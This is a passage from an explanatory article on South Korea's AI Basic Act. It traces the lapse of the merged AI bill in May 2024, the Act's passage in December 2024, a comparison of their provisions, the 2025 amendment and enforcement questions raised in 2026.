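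On 3 December 2024 the groups submitted the draft as a petition for legislation. Chang and colleagues report that the Democratic Party lawmaker Kim Nam-geun introduced the petition for them. No lawmaker introduced the draft as an ordinary bill.

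## The lapse in May 2024 and the law that followed

After 14 February 2023, the merged bill still needed a vote by the full science and ICT committee, but it never got one. It lapsed on 29 May 2024, together with Lee's bill and the other six original bills.

### From the subcommittee's vote to the end of the term

Lawmakers kept filing AI bills after the merger, including one on AI liability on 28 February 2023. That bill's statement of reasons, translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023), calls AI a top policy task "for national survival". The science ministry answered the civil-society groups in April, and the Human Rights Commission issued its opinion in August.

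The ministry's revised bill, which dropped "permit first, regulate later", is harder to date. It had no formal standing, because only the committee could replace the text its subcommittee had approved. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*, a newspaper report on the lapse, still lists the principle among the bill's contents. The English version misleadingly calls it "priority approval", although the principle meant release without a licence.

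The accounts of the bill mention no further committee debate or vote on it. Lee did not win a seat in the general election of April 2024, and Min Hyung-bae was the only one of the seven lead sponsors who did. The old Assembly still had several weeks left, and Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* mentions rumours of a deal in May. The last plenary session closed on 28 May without a deal.

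### Why the bill failed

The dispute over permitting first, the usual explanation for the lapse, probably slowed the bill but can't be the whole explanation. Asia Economy's August 2024 interview, *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'*, reports that the bill failed to win consensus amid controversy over such principles. But the ministry was willing to drop the clause, and the next Assembly passed a law even though the same groups still had serious objections.

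In *Is South Korea interested in artificial intelligence at the national level?*, a blogger who looked up the lapsed bills soon afterwards blamed slow committee review and low political priority. That explanation fits the dates better than lack of time does, since the committee had fifteen months, while the next Assembly passed a law less than seven months after its first day.

The committee also handled other matters, including telecoms and broadcasting. A bill to repeal the law on mobile-phone subsidies lapsed on the same day, but the government and ruling party had supported that bill while the opposition party opposed it. The AI bill had sponsors from both main parties and no comparable party split, so it seems to have stalled in a committee divided over other issues rather than because a majority opposed it.

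The bill may also have become outdated. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, legislators had originally focused on permitting AI first. None of the merged bill's published summaries mentions generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, whereas most of the bills filed in 2024 had rules for it. Members who expected to need such rules had less reason to pass the older bill quickly.

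### Nine, twelve or thirteen lapsed bills

Published counts of the lapsed AI bills differ, mainly because they include different kinds of bill. Lee & Ko's *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI*, a law firm's survey from autumn 2024, gives nine. The blogger lists twelve titles, but two of those bills were about AI education and one was about AI industrial complexes.

Without those three, nine bills remain: the seven that the subcommittee merged, the February 2023 liability bill, and Ahn Cheol-soo's bill on responsibility and regulation. Lee & Ko do not list the bills they counted, but they very likely reached their figure this way. The merged bill is also missing from the blogger's list, as expected.

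Yang Seung-yub counts thirteen bills, also without listing them. The thirteenth may be a bill that the blogger's search missed. Yang calls all thirteen framework bills, but the bills the blogger found include an education bill, which is not a framework act for AI.

### The 19 bills of the next Assembly

The 22nd Assembly began on 30 May 2024. Its members had filed six AI framework bills by August and eleven by late October, and Yang Seung-yub puts the final number at 21. The science and ICT committee merged 19 of them. Shin & Kim's list of sponsors includes Min Hyung-bae and Ahn Cheol-soo, who had both sponsored bills that lapsed in May.

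Lee & Ko thought the new bills differed little in basic structure from those of the previous Assembly. The title of the resulting AI Basic Act is also similar to that of the previous Assembly's merged bill. Both mention establishing a foundation for trust, but the bill's title referred to "fostering the AI industry" and the Act's refers to developing AI. Committee members had argued over whether to include the word "industry" in the title.

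Asia Economy's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* and OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both date the first proposal to July 2020, the month Lee filed his bill. This places his bill at the start of the discussion, but neither source traces a provision of the Act to it in particular.

The committee held a public hearing on 25 September. The two main parties' policy chiefs agreed on 13 November to pass the law, and the subcommittee approved it on 21 November. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that members of that committee disagreed on 17 December about the law's scope, copyright in training data and the ministry's new power to investigate companies. The ministry replied that later legislation could deal with such matters.

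Lee Geon-tae, a member of the judiciary committee, objected to the exemption for AI used in defence or national security, but it stayed in the law. Yang Seung-yub quotes him as complaining that the exemption seemed to remove half of what the law covered. An official answered that the EU's AI law also leaves out national security, and that security agencies discuss the subject among themselves.

On 26 December 2024 the plenary passed the Act, with 260 of the 264 members present in favor. The vote came three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and less than two weeks after the Assembly impeached him. Choi observes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the political turmoil did not prevent overwhelming support from both sides.

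### The merged bill and the AI Basic Act compared

The right-hand column follows the summaries of the Act by Shin & Kim and Yang Seung-yub.

| Provision | Merged bill, February 2023 | AI Basic Act, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | A plan for fostering AI | A plan from the science minister every three years |
| National committee | An AI committee of unknown rank | A committee under the president, who chairs it |
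| Ethics principles | A basis in statute | A basis in statute, still without legal force |
| Special category | "High-risk" AI | "High-impact" AI, in eleven areas |
| Notice to users | For high-risk AI | For high-impact and generative AI, with labels on generated output |
| Reliability | A general duty to take measures | Named duties, including risk management and human oversight |
| Fines | None reported | Up to 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars |
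| "Permit first, regulate later" | An express principle | No such clause in either summary |

Because the president chairs the committee, it has the authority over ministries needed to address Lee's complaint about scattered support. The committee has up to 45 members, most of them from outside government. Yang Seung-yub objects that these outside members must be AI experts, so the people AI affects are not guaranteed a voice.

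The Act's "high-impact" AI is largely the earlier "high-risk" category renamed, with the same two-part test. The Act also covers transport, public services and education, which Yoon Doo-hyun's 2022 list did not. Most of the bills before the Assembly in October 2024 still used "high-risk", so the change of term probably came late in the process.

Companies must now check before launch whether their system is high-impact, though asking the ministry for confirmation remains optional. The Act also distinguishes firms that develop AI from firms that use it in their own products and services, as BSA had asked in 2023.

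For high-impact systems a company must have:

- a plan for managing risks
- a way of explaining the system, including an outline of its training data
- measures to protect users
- human supervision
- written records of what it has done to keep the system safe and reliable

A separate article requires operators of the largest AI systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the minister.

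The fines are narrower than the table suggests. A company can be fined directly for failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and a large foreign company can be fined directly for failing to appoint a Korean agent. But if the maker of a system for scoring job interviews has no risk plan, the minister may investigate after a complaint or on suspicion, and may then order the company to fix the problem or to stop. The company risks a fine only if it disobeys the order.

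In that respect the Act still regulates later, though it omits the slogan "permit first, regulate later." It also still permits first, because a company can release a high-impact system after doing its own assessment.

### Which objections the Act met

The Act met several of the demands critics had made in 2023. It dropped the permit-first clause, added limited penalties, and replaced a vague duty with specific ones. It also listed public services, so it covered some of the government systems that had worried the critics.

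They got about half of what they wanted on human rights impact assessments. Businesses using high-impact AI must "endeavor" to assess its effects on basic rights, and public bodies are to give preference to products that have been assessed. Companies that do not sell to the state have little reason to do an assessment.

The Act bans no use of AI. Of the eleven bills that Lee & Ko compared, only Kwon Chil-seung's had a prohibited category, and it allowed exceptions, such as searching for missing children. The Act also did not create the independent supervisor or the route to compensation that the groups wanted.

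In October 2024, before the final text existed, the groups had also criticised the new bills' definitions. Most of the bills defined AI as human intellectual abilities, such as learning or judgement, realised by electronic means. The groups pointed out that this would cover even translation software that predated neural networks. They preferred the OECD's narrower definition, which European and American rules already used. A law that covers nearly all software is difficult to enforce.

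They also complained that the bills were vague about who had to obey them. Lawyers were still raising this objection after the Act took effect.

### The Act since January 2026

The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) reports that the Assembly passed an amendment on 30 December 2025 that combined nine bills and mainly gave a legal basis to initiatives the government had already announced. One of these was renaming the president's committee the National AI Strategy Committee. IAPP, in a commentary on the draft enforcement decree, interpreted the new name as marking a shift from oversight to economic growth.

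The government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026. Some of it took effect two days later and the rest on 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The July provisions promote AI in the public sector and support people who have difficulty using it. The draft decree included job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region in that group. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the amendment made the duties or fines stricter.

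So far the ministry has prioritized guidance over penalties. Sim Jae-min (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, describes this as the approach for the Act's first year and says Amazon's cloud business holds it up as an example to other countries. IAPP criticized the draft decree, arguing that postponed consequences and a narrow scope left the regulation largely symbolic. By contrast, the think tank ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) warned that blunt mandates would undermine the Act's strengths in promoting AI.

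Companies have mostly struggled to work out what the Act requires. Jo Byeo-ri (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them about the duties to notify users and label AI output.

The problem of who must obey the Act is clearest in lending. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports a talk by the lawyer Kang Ji-won on 16 November. In Kang's example, a bank builds its own AI to screen loan applications. Because it offers its customers loans, not AI, it could argue that it is neither a business that develops AI nor one that uses it, as the Act defines them. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them. Kang said the law should be clear enough to rule out this argument, but did not claim that the argument was correct.

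The exceptions add to the doubt. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a lawyer's guide for companies, Lee Kwang-wook (2026) notes that the duty to notify users does not apply where a business uses AI only for its internal work. That makes sense for a tool that summarises office documents. Loan screening is also internal work in a way, but the decision affects someone outside the bank.

At the same event, Jung Jun-hwa, of the Assembly's research service, said the Act still did not adequately cover remedies and compensation. He also wanted clearer rules on how developers and operators share responsibility when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) causes harm. But he advised lawmakers to study the social and economic effects of any new rule before adopting it.

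Further changes will probably come as amendments. Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that on 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee decided the government should revise the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones. The committee made an exception for defence and security, which is to get its own law. Lee Geon-tae had objected to leaving that field out.
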